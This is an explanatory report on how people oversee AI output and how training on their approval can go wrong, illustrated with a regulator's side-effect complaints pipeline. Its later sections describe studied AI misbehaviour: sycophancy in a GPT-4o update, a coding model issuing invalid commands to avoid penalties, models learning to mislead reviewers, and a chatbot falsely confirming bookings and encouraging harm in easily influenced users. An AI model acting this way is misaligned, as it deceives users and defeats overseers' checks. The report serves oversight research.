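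Some people report losing skills when they work with AI. Anthropic (2025), in *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Some worried about a "paradox of supervision", in which checking the AI's code takes the skills they were losing by no longer writing code. One missed learning about a system by reading its documentation while looking for a fault. Others were unconcerned. One admitted to losing skills but expected to recover them if necessary, and another had learned faster by testing more ideas. People also stepped in less often. In the company's logs, the average number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1 in six months. But better models could explain that, and nobody tested the engineers' skills. The survey wasn't anonymous, and its respondents worked for the company that makes the AI.

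Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines and autocomplete, and that the harm is modest and temporary. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise in the middle of a long plan. They add that users already report trouble staying attentive, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up.

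The reply shows that overseeing an agent is harder than using a search engine, but not that people can't learn to do it. Reports of current trouble can't show whether it will last. The increase in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users is at best weak evidence of adaptation. A better test would be to follow new overseers for a year, plant errors in their agents' work every month, and have them do some of the work unaided. If they caught fewer errors over time and their unaided work got worse, the argument would be much stronger.

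### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing designs, one of which asked people to record their own view before seeing the AI's suggestion. The others made people wait 30 seconds for the suggestion or click a button to see it. When people chose which ingredient to replace, the three designs together reduced the share of wrong suggestions they followed from 64% to 48%, and recovered a little under half of the accuracy they had lost by seeing the AI's answer. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short delay. The regulator's analyst can't write her own row for all 10,000 complaints, but she can do it for her random sample before she opens the pipeline's version. This also protects her estimate of the pass rate.

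Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment found the designs that forced reflection more complex. They also liked and trusted these designs slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. Forcing reflection mainly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions about an AI's plan on 214 people doing writing tasks. Asking about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental effort. But users found it more helpful to be asked what would happen if a key step changed. An organisation that chooses its review questions by user ratings could therefore choose ones that reduce overreliance less.

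*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also cites five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. For the complaints, a link from each row to the exact sentence it came from would make checking easier, though it wouldn't reveal a fall that the row leaves out.

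**Planted errors.** Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding known errors to the AI's output to see whether reviewers catch them. Suppose the regulator plants ten errors in the analyst's sample, and she catches seven of them and 14 real ones. If she catches real errors at the same rate, the sample contained about 20 real errors and she missed about six. But with only ten planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The planted errors must be as hard to find as the real ones. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, reviewers caught 82% of misspelt numbers but just 31% of errors that depended on the rules, so a test using only misspelt numbers would have overstated their reliability. Someone must also remove the planted errors before the committee sees the table.

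Mitchell and colleagues recommend moving people between tasks, enforcing breaks, and having them regularly do the underlying work without AI. Some of Anthropic's engineers already practise without AI to maintain their skills. Both ideas follow from the theory, but none of these sources measures whether they help people catch more of an AI's errors. Rotation could also increase disagreement, since each new reviewer has her own idea of what counts as a fall. Reading raw complaints for an hour a month takes little enough time to be worth trying anyway, and the analyst might find new kinds of error while doing it.

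If an analyst's manager judges her by how quickly the table goes out, she has a reason to approve it. Mitchell and colleagues would give the review to someone who gains nothing from approval, and would drop targets that reward volume. This is sensible, but it also hasn't been tested directly in this setting. Paying reviewers for accuracy may not be a substitute. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a bonus for the top 10% of reviewers made no meaningful difference, although it was only £0.75 and a real job involves stronger incentives.

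In the same experiment, reviewers who had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected one made fewer corrections. They missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. When a missed error is worse than a false alarm, as with side effects, the analyst should be able to flag a row with one click and supply the correction later.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating it as a warning sign when reviews get shorter but approval rates stay the same, though they caution that tracking review time is a form of workplace surveillance. Review time may also be a weak signal. In Beck and colleagues' raw data, it had almost no correlation with accuracy, although slower reviewers did somewhat better after adjustment for other differences.

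### When to average disagreement and when to keep it

Averaging analysts' judgements makes sense when the question has one right answer and their errors are independent. If three analysts are each right 80% of the time, a majority of them is right about 90% of the time. The gain shrinks if the analysts share a source of error. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, the share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38% when the screen highlighted those labels in advance. Someone who saw only the increased agreement might have concluded that the labels had become more reliable.

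A majority vote can also catch fewer errors than a single reviewer when most people miss the error. If three reviewers, working independently, each have a 31% chance of catching a rule-based error, at least two of them will catch it only 23% of the time. At least one will catch it 67% of the time. For a possible death or serious fall, the regulator should therefore investigate even if only one reviewer flags the case, and accept more false alarms.

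Averaging analysts' judgements is a mistake when the analysts are using different criteria. If half of them count a patient who grabbed the rail as having fallen and half don't, an average of half a fall matches nobody's view. One way to detect this is to have each analyst regrade the disputed cases some weeks later, without seeing the earlier grades. If each analyst gives the same answer as before, they probably have different criteria, and collecting more votes won't resolve the disagreement.

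The analysts should then write down their reasons and take the question to whoever decides what the table is for. The committee might choose separate columns for falls and near-falls, which keeps both views and lets the pipeline apply each one consistently. If the committee needs a single count, it can choose one definition, and the analysts should keep the original labels in case it changes its mind. In research on contested ideas such as hate speech, disagreement between people may be part of the finding, and a single combined label would hide it.

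## Can AI help analysts judge what they cannot easily check?

Taking more care helps the regulator's analyst only with outputs she can judge. The agent's report on falls may be 80 pages long, too much to hold in mind, and the table has 10,000 rows, too many to read. If the report adjusts for age with a statistical method she never studied, she can't find out by rereading it whether the agent used the method properly.

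An analyst may not notice that she needs help. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without any sign of failure. People who missed the hidden faults were often highly confident. They ran generic checks, failed to produce evidence that would have exposed the fault, or misread the evidence when they had it.

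Researchers call the use of AI to help people judge AI "scalable oversight" or "amplified oversight". The AI can break an output into smaller pieces, point out possible faults, or judge the cases where it has high confidence and leave the rest to people.

### Splitting an answer into claims

People who supply preferences for training usually read two long answers and pick the better one. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, present an interface that breaks the answers up first:

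1. GPT-4 splits each sentence into claims that carry one piece of information each, using the original words as far as possible.
2. Another model scores each claim's relevance to the user's question, and the display shows less relevant claims in paler grey.
3. The software links similar claims in the two answers and labels each link with a keyword.
4. The person points at a claim or keyword to highlight the matching text, then chooses an answer. The full answers stay available.

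In the main study, 160 online participants each made five comparisons with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. Their choices matched existing human preference labels 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it. Among the 138 participants who were not fully certain, DxHF raised agreement by 6.4 points. Comparisons took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF.

People still disagreed with the labels in a third of cases, compared with half if they had guessed. The labels are other people's preferences, not facts. The researchers removed questions that need specialist knowledge, so the study shows that splitting answers into claims can help with long answers but doesn't test whether it helps with expert ones. One participant warned that a person who reads only the claims may miss the overall impression.

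Splitting the complaint as well as the pipeline's output would make sense for the regulator. "The patient fell twice in the kitchen last month" would then have its own line, next to a row that lists only a dry mouth. But if the software scored relevance against the analyst's original instruction, which asked for effects the patient blames on the medicine, it might give that line a low score and print it in the palest grey.

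Splitting a question into subtasks can lose its purpose in a similar way. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, took 191 questions on which GPT-5 mini had low confidence. They had the model divide each question into subtasks and pass the ones it was unsure about to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual searches, but did not rise on three sets of questions about detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be acting suspiciously, the model produced subtasks about gardening and none about whether the AI was being deceptive.

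### Having an AI look for faults

An AI critic reads an output and comments on what may be wrong with it. For the dry-mouth row, a useful comment would be "The patient also reports two falls", which the analyst could confirm by reading one sentence.

The best-known early example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI built from a model in the GPT-4 family and described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the rankings to train the critic. Newer models have replaced both CriticGPT and the version of ChatGPT it critiqued, but few later studies compare people alone, a critic alone and the two together so directly.

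The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Even so, CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, the comparison came out like this:

| Who wrote the review | Coverage of serious problems | Invented or trivial problems |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | Lowest | Fewest |
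| CriticGPT alone | Much higher than people alone | Most |
| People editing CriticGPT's review | Similar to CriticGPT | In between |

People therefore helped mainly by deleting false complaints. They often removed the critic's comments but less often added their own. In blind comparisons, contractors preferred CriticGPT's review to a person's 63% of the time, and the joint review to a person's 60% of the time.

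Every bug in these tests was one that a person had inserted or already found, so the results don't measure how well the critic finds bugs that people overlook. McAleese and colleagues came closer to testing this when they ran the critic on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second reviewers working without critiques lowered the rating that far for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic probably found real faults, but its reports also determined which answers were rechecked, and the reviewers read those reports before judging, so persuasion may explain some of the gap.

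The researchers also tried problems with known answers. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming contest problem was correct, with an AI critique of each. The critiques made no significant difference. The critic often couldn't find the bugs either, so it was little help on the problems where people most needed it.

OpenAI has since put a newer critic into everyday use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) argues that coding agents now produce more code than people can check thoroughly. Trębacz (2025) reported in a talk of the same name that an AI reviewer examines every proposed change to the company's own code and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive. The reviewer did much better when it could see the whole body of code instead of only the changed lines. For the same reason, a critic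 of the complaints table should have the full complaint. Positive reactions don't show how many bugs the reviewer misses, and Trębacz listed overreliance by developers among the new risks.

### Giving people the cases where the AI is unsure

Even with a critic, the analyst still has to judge every output. In December 2024, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed aiming for complementarity, which means combining human and AI judgements so that the result is better than either alone. This is possible only if people and AI make different mistakes and there is a way to tell which answer to use.

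Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of those attempts that agreed with its most common verdict. The researchers kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the majority vote of several online raters for the remaining 280 sentences.

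| Who judged the 280 uncertain sentences | Accuracy on those 280 | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| People without help | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| People who saw the AI's search results and quotations | 84.5% | 91.3% |

People working alone on all the sentences reached only 80.6%, so they helped because they judged the uncertain ones. These were just 15% of the total, so an improvement of 10.8 points on them raised the overall result by only about 1.6 points.

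Two details make the results look somewhat better than they are. The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold because it worked well on these same sentences. The raters who saw evidence also took part later than those who didn't, when many had already practised. In a still later round, the combination reached 90.3% with no help for the raters, and evidence no longer made a detectable difference. Practice may therefore account for part of the increase from 89.3% to 91.3%. However, evidence also improved accuracy in a separate comparison between groups that worked during the same period.

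The regulator could have its pipeline read each complaint ten times and send the analyst the rows where the readings differ. Like uncertainty sampling, this would miss errors that the model makes consistently, probably including the one in the dry-mouth row.

### Do people and AI do better together?

DeepMind's result is better than usual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

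| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| AI better than people when each worked alone | −0.54 |
| People better than AI when each worked alone | +0.46 |

Vaccaro and colleagues cite a study in which an AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. When people classified pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. When they looked for fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement.

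This is discouraging for an analyst who wants help with work beyond her expertise. Losses were associated with choosing between set options, as she does when she approves or rejects an output, and with tasks where the AI is stronger than the person, which is where she most wants help. But in over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. Their average was positive (+0.22), but too uncertain to rule out chance.

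Most of those experiments used AI from before today's language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) therefore repeated the exercise using only studies of generative AI, with AI agents finding the studies and extracting the numbers. Across 420 papers, people with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also covered AI alone, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, so stronger models have not removed the problem. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, which fits DeepMind's approach, but the studies differed in too many other ways to show that the division caused the improvement. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process.

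Two newer experiments show why dividing the work between people and AI by confidence may add little. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 mini scored 68.9% and the majority vote of online raters scored 49.9%. The best combination scored 69.3%, a gain that could easily be due to chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which ones, no better than random guessing on the deception questions.

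Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found room to improve accuracy by combining human and AI judgments, but no reliable way to do it. They had 416 online raters judge 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe or whether a model was lying, and deliberately chose material on which AI models did poorly. The raters' majority vote was right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet 65.3%. Always picking the right answer when either had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and raters. Even with the best selection rule for each, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the humans or the AI alone, whichever was better.

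Nearly all the raters in these experiments were members of the public. An analyst who knows medicines may be right more often when the AI is wrong. The 2026 meta-analysis found that online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, which gives some reason to hope that analysts would gain more.

### What if the helper has the same blind spots?

A critic built on the same model as the pipeline is likely to share the pipeline's errors, as two AI judges on one model do. The analyst would then see two systems agree and feel more confident in a wrong row. Using a different model for the critic may not solve this, because different models also tend to fail on the same cases.

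Shi, Christ and colleagues measured this overlap. The correlation between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's was 0.60, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. Between people and a model, it was 0.41. For two judges with the same error rate, the effect is easy to calculate:

share of one judge's errors that the other gets right = (1 − correlation) × (1 − error rate)

Suppose each judge is wrong on 35% of cases, roughly as in that experiment. If their errors were unrelated, the second judge would be right on 65% of the cases the first got wrong. That share falls to 38% if their errors have a correlation of 0.41, and to 26% if the correlation is 0.60. A second model is therefore worth having, but it is a weaker check than one might expect from a model with a different maker, and an unaided person adds more. When the two judges disagree, someone still has to work out which is right.

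A critic can be useful even when it comes from the same model as the system it checks. OpenAI started CriticGPT and the ChatGPT versions in its experiments from the same underlying model, and CriticGPT still caught bugs that contractors missed. Asking a model to look for faults can bring out knowledge it didn't use when it wrote the answer. But the critic probably won't apply a criterion that nobody has given it. If the regulator's analyst never says that falls count, changing the model won't fix the omission.

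### What if it persuades instead of informing?

AI help can also pass the AI's blind spots on to raters, which makes them less useful as a check on it. Shi, Christ and colleagues showed some raters three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% against 62.5% without help. But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, and rose by 7.3 points on those it got right. When Gemini helped divide questions into subtasks, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The researchers caution that their comparison does not establish that the help caused these changes, but the pattern fits the automation bias seen in other experiments.

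*Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of such help, concludes that it is hard to help people who can already see the output of an AI they know is usually right. Jain and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by withholding the verdict. They compared nine forms of help on sentences their AI fact-checker was unsure about. When raters saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict together, they did better where the AI was right and significantly worse where it was wrong. When they saw only search results and word-for-word quotations with links, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right. The evidence did no detectable harm where the AI was wrong, with accuracy at 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help.

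Giving raters two opposing AI arguments neither helped nor hurt. Once the raters had more practice, evidence alone stopped helping, and giving them evidence, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence level together made them less accurate than giving them no help.

For the complaints, the software could provide evidence without a verdict by highlighting every sentence about the patient's health and letting the analyst decide what belongs in the row. Like links from rows to their source sentences, highlighting won't show what the software missed, so she should also read some complaints in full without it. Evidence is less useful for the statistical method in the falls report, because a quotation from a textbook won't show whether the method suits these data. A better test would be to run the agent's method on a small dataset with a known answer. If it finds a difference in falls where the regulator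 has made sure there is none, she can reject it without understanding the mathematics.

### Measuring the analyst with and without help

The regulator can also use cases with known answers to test whether a helper improves the analyst's judgement. It could collect rows that colleagues have already checked carefully against the complaints, then show her a random half with the helper and the rest without it. It could score her judgements separately for the rows the pipeline got right and the rows it got wrong.

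The separate scores matter because an average can rise while she gets worse at catching errors. Suppose the pipeline gets 80% of rows right:

| | Good rows she approves | Bad rows she rejects | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 80% | 60% | 76% |
| With help | 90% | 40% | 80% |

The AI helper has raised the analyst's overall accuracy by four points, but a third of the errors she used to catch now reach the committee. If her main job is to catch errors, she does it better without the helper.

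The test needs plenty of bad rows. With 50 bad rows in each half, a fall from 60% to 40% would only just stand out from chance, so the regulator would learn almost nothing from a trial on a few dozen ordinary rows. The regulator should also repeat the test every few months and whenever it changes the model, since Jain and colleagues' raters outgrew a form of help that had worked earlier.

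## What happens when a system is trained on analysts' approval?

An AI helper can make an analyst more willing to approve both good and bad rows. Training on her approvals can build the same effect into the pipeline, because it makes the kinds of output she approves more common, whether they were right or she couldn't see what was wrong. If she approves rows without opening the complaints, a row that omits the falls is as likely to be approved as a complete one.

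### How a wrong answer can win

Suppose the agent can answer the committee's question about falls in two ways. It can say, plainly and correctly, that the complaints can't settle the question because too many of them give no age. Or it can give a persuasive but wrong answer, reporting with a neat chart that patients on blood pressure medicines fall twice as often, without accounting for these patients being older.

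The analyst approves the plain answer 55% of the time, because it looks like unfinished work. She spots the fault in the persuasive answer 30% of the time and rejects it. When she misses the fault, she approves the answer 90% of the time:

approval of the wrong answer = 0.70 × 0.90 = 63%

The wrong answer therefore scores higher. The right one would score higher only if she spotted the fault more than 39% of the time (1 − 0.55 ÷ 0.90).

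Training can turn this small gap into a large change in behaviour. In an idealised form of training, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also analyses, the effect is:

new odds of the wrong answer = old odds × exp(approval gap ÷ β)

RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for training on people's preferences. β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. The table is for an agent that starts by giving each answer half the time.

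| | Wrong answers | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 59% |
| After training, β = 0.05 | 83% | 62% |
| After training, β = 0.02 | 98% | 63% |

Someone who watched only the approval rate would see a modest improvement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this kind of failure reward hacking, and defines it as high predicted reward without correspondingly high true value to people.

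### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people noticeably more. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

OpenAI published two accounts within days. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which had produced "overly supportive but disingenuous" responses. According to the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes to memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which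 had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before release, the update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but some were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' ratings over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

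The user trial was a poor check because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, which the update had also used for training. A model that had become better at winning approval would do well in that trial even if its answers had not improved.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

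OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and neither account includes a test that removed only the thumbs ratings. The episode is therefore better evidence that approval ratings can hide a problem than that thumbs ratings caused this one.

### Two other systems trained on live reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of one such signal. Users of Meta's chatbot can put a heart on a response, but do so for only about one message in 1,000. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts, then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight the prediction carried.

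In a live trial, the version with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more hearts than the version with no such weight, and the version with a larger weight received 28% more. Both scored lower on helpfulness and safety. Their tone became bubblier, and too much weight on hearts produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also gave lower scores to some justified refusals, since people rarely put a heart on a refusal.

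This happened because hearts were a poor measure of a good answer, not because the reward model was bad at predicting them. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users gave.

Programmers who use a coding tool are closer to the regulator's analyst, because they need the result to work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. In one trial, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

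Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff noticed the second problem when the editing rate fell, and corrected the scoring in both cases.

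Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each attempt by the system to cheat works like a bug report. That is reasonable for a broken command, which a programmer sees at once, but an analyst won't report a missing fall, because they don't know about it.

### When training makes errors harder to catch

Two experiments from 2024 looked for subtler effects, both using small models that are now outdated. The first, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested whether preference training makes a model right more often or only more convincing.

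In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with reading experience had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. The researchers used 250 questions per task and compared people's verdicts with known answers. They trained the story models using reward models based on human judgements. They rewarded the programming model when its code passed the two easiest tests for each problem, which roughly imitated how the students checked code.

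| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. After training, the story model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programs became harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer checking the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often.

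In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later examined the code and found that training had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward models were never given the stories. The language model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so a more persuasive argument was almost the only way to score higher.

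Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups with full stories, a newer Llama model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but the reward hacking didn't return, so the original result may depend on the older model as well as the shortened stories. They report that the original team regards the limited information as part of the design, since real reviewers can't check everything either.

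The critics did not repeat the study with people, so the false approvals in the table still describe those models. But the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary preference training. It is more useful as a warning about situations where both the model and whoever rewards it lack the facts. The regulator would recreate that situation if its pipeline processed only the first page of each complaint and its analyst approved rows without opening the complaints.

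### Behaviour aimed at the most easily influenced users

In the second experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on simulated thumbs ratings, with other language models playing the users. The main model was Llama 3 8B, which had already had safety training, and the researchers retrained it repeatedly on its latest conversations.

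In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error. After training, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, where users gave good ratings to encouragement, the model began to encourage the harmful urges they described, such as returning to drugs.

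Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the second setting easy to influence, with background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in these users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The change would barely affect an average over all users, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

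The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using an AI judge to remove harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the false confirmations, but the model began discouraging people from booking, which is harder to detect.

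No real person took part, and the researchers concede that some of the simulated reactions were unrealistic. They also note that paid raters are less exposed to targeting, because a model usually has no information about who will grade it. But if the prompt in an analyst's pipeline includes the reviewer's name or past comments, training could in principle produce thorough rows for a careful reviewer and merely tidy ones for a colleague who never opens the complaints.

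### What newer models show

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) suggests that ordinary preference training causes less sycophancy than these experiments might imply. The researchers tested three open models at each stage of training on three measures of sycophancy. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Before that stage, each score had reached at least 92% of its later level. Most of the sycophancy apparently came from earlier training on ordinary text and on example answers written for the models to imitate.

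The preferences themselves also lean only slightly towards agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human comparisons. In the collection that leaned most towards agreement, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%. Much of this preference for agreement was harmless because the user was right. But when a user made an unjustified moral claim, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited for a study of diverse values favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points.

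These results weaken the claim that training on human preferences inevitably produces flattery. They apply less to a pipeline that learns continually from its own users, because Yang and colleagues studied models trained on fixed sets of comparisons. They also measured agreement with the user, which is a different fault from a hidden error such as the dry-mouth row.

### Tired approvals as training data

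Mitchell and colleagues propose that fatigue could make the problem reinforce itself without anyone intending it. A tired overseer approves a plan because it reads smoothly. The developer counts her approval as a success and trains the system on it. It then produces more confident summaries and simpler plans, which are easier to skim, so she examines the next plan even less.

The loop is a hypothesis, and the paper calls it only a potential loop. Each step is plausible, but the paper reports no experiment in which the whole cycle occurred. Tiredness alone wouldn't cause it. If an exhausted analyst approves everything, her approvals don't show which outputs are better, so the system can learn little from them. The loop would occur only if she stayed selective but selected for the wrong things, such as fluency.

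Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the related proposal that hired raters working in the same stressful conditions may all shift their judgements in the same direction. Like other shared errors, this shift wouldn't be removed by averaging or revealed by agreement checks. The proposal is also untested, and most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content rather than people who compare answers.

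Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer shows signs of fatigue. Such a pattern would be suggestive, but harder cases late in the day could also produce it. An experiment could provide stronger evidence. The regulator could assign complaints at random to the first and last hours of its analysts' shifts, train one copy of the pipeline on each set of approvals, and have rested analysts check both copies against complaints with known answers. If the hypothesis is right, the copy trained on late approvals will make more errors that people miss, and the gap will grow with each round of training. If the gap stays the same, approvals from tired analysts do some harm but don't create a feedback loop.

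### Judging after the consequences are known

The most direct defence is to ask for approval later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping assistant on ratings given at the end of the conversation and another on ratings given after the evaluator had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the television the customer bought had the resolution she needed. Language models played the customers during training.

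When assistants were trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but the customers' real benefit fell. One assistant claimed that two televisions met a requirement when neither did. When the ratings were given after seeing simulated outcomes, satisfaction and benefit both rose. The simulated outcomes don't have to be perfect, but they must not depend on what the assistant told the customer. Otherwise a false promise could improve the simulated outcome as well as the rating.

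The researchers then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on approval, because people could not tell the harmful assistant from the useful one at the time. But the experiment used small models and a single requirement that the item either clearly met or clearly didn't. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulation.

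For the complaints, analysts could grade a row with hindsight by waiting until a pharmacist has phoned the patient. The regulator would need to choose some of those patients at random, because choosing only patients whose rows look serious would leave out the woman who fell in her kitchen.

### Separate audits and weighted reviewers

A second defence is to keep some carefully checked cases out of training. Each month, a colleague could write the rows for 200 random complaints before seeing the pipeline's version, then score the pipeline against them. If the analysts' approval rate rises while this score stays flat or falls, the regulator should stop training. When the score is near 80%, a change of less than about 8 points between two months could be due to chance, so a slow decline would take several months to detect.

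No study here tests whether such audits lead to better systems, but there is good evidence that they can expose the problem. Wen and colleagues used known answers to reveal the gap between approval and correctness in their experiment. Cursor runs separate tests before each release. OpenAI also had separate tests, but none for the fault that mattered, so an audit of the complaints should look specifically for omissions. The audit also needs fresh complaints each time, because if the regulator keeps choosing whichever version does best on the same 200, the score on those complaints becomes another target for the system to be optimized toward.

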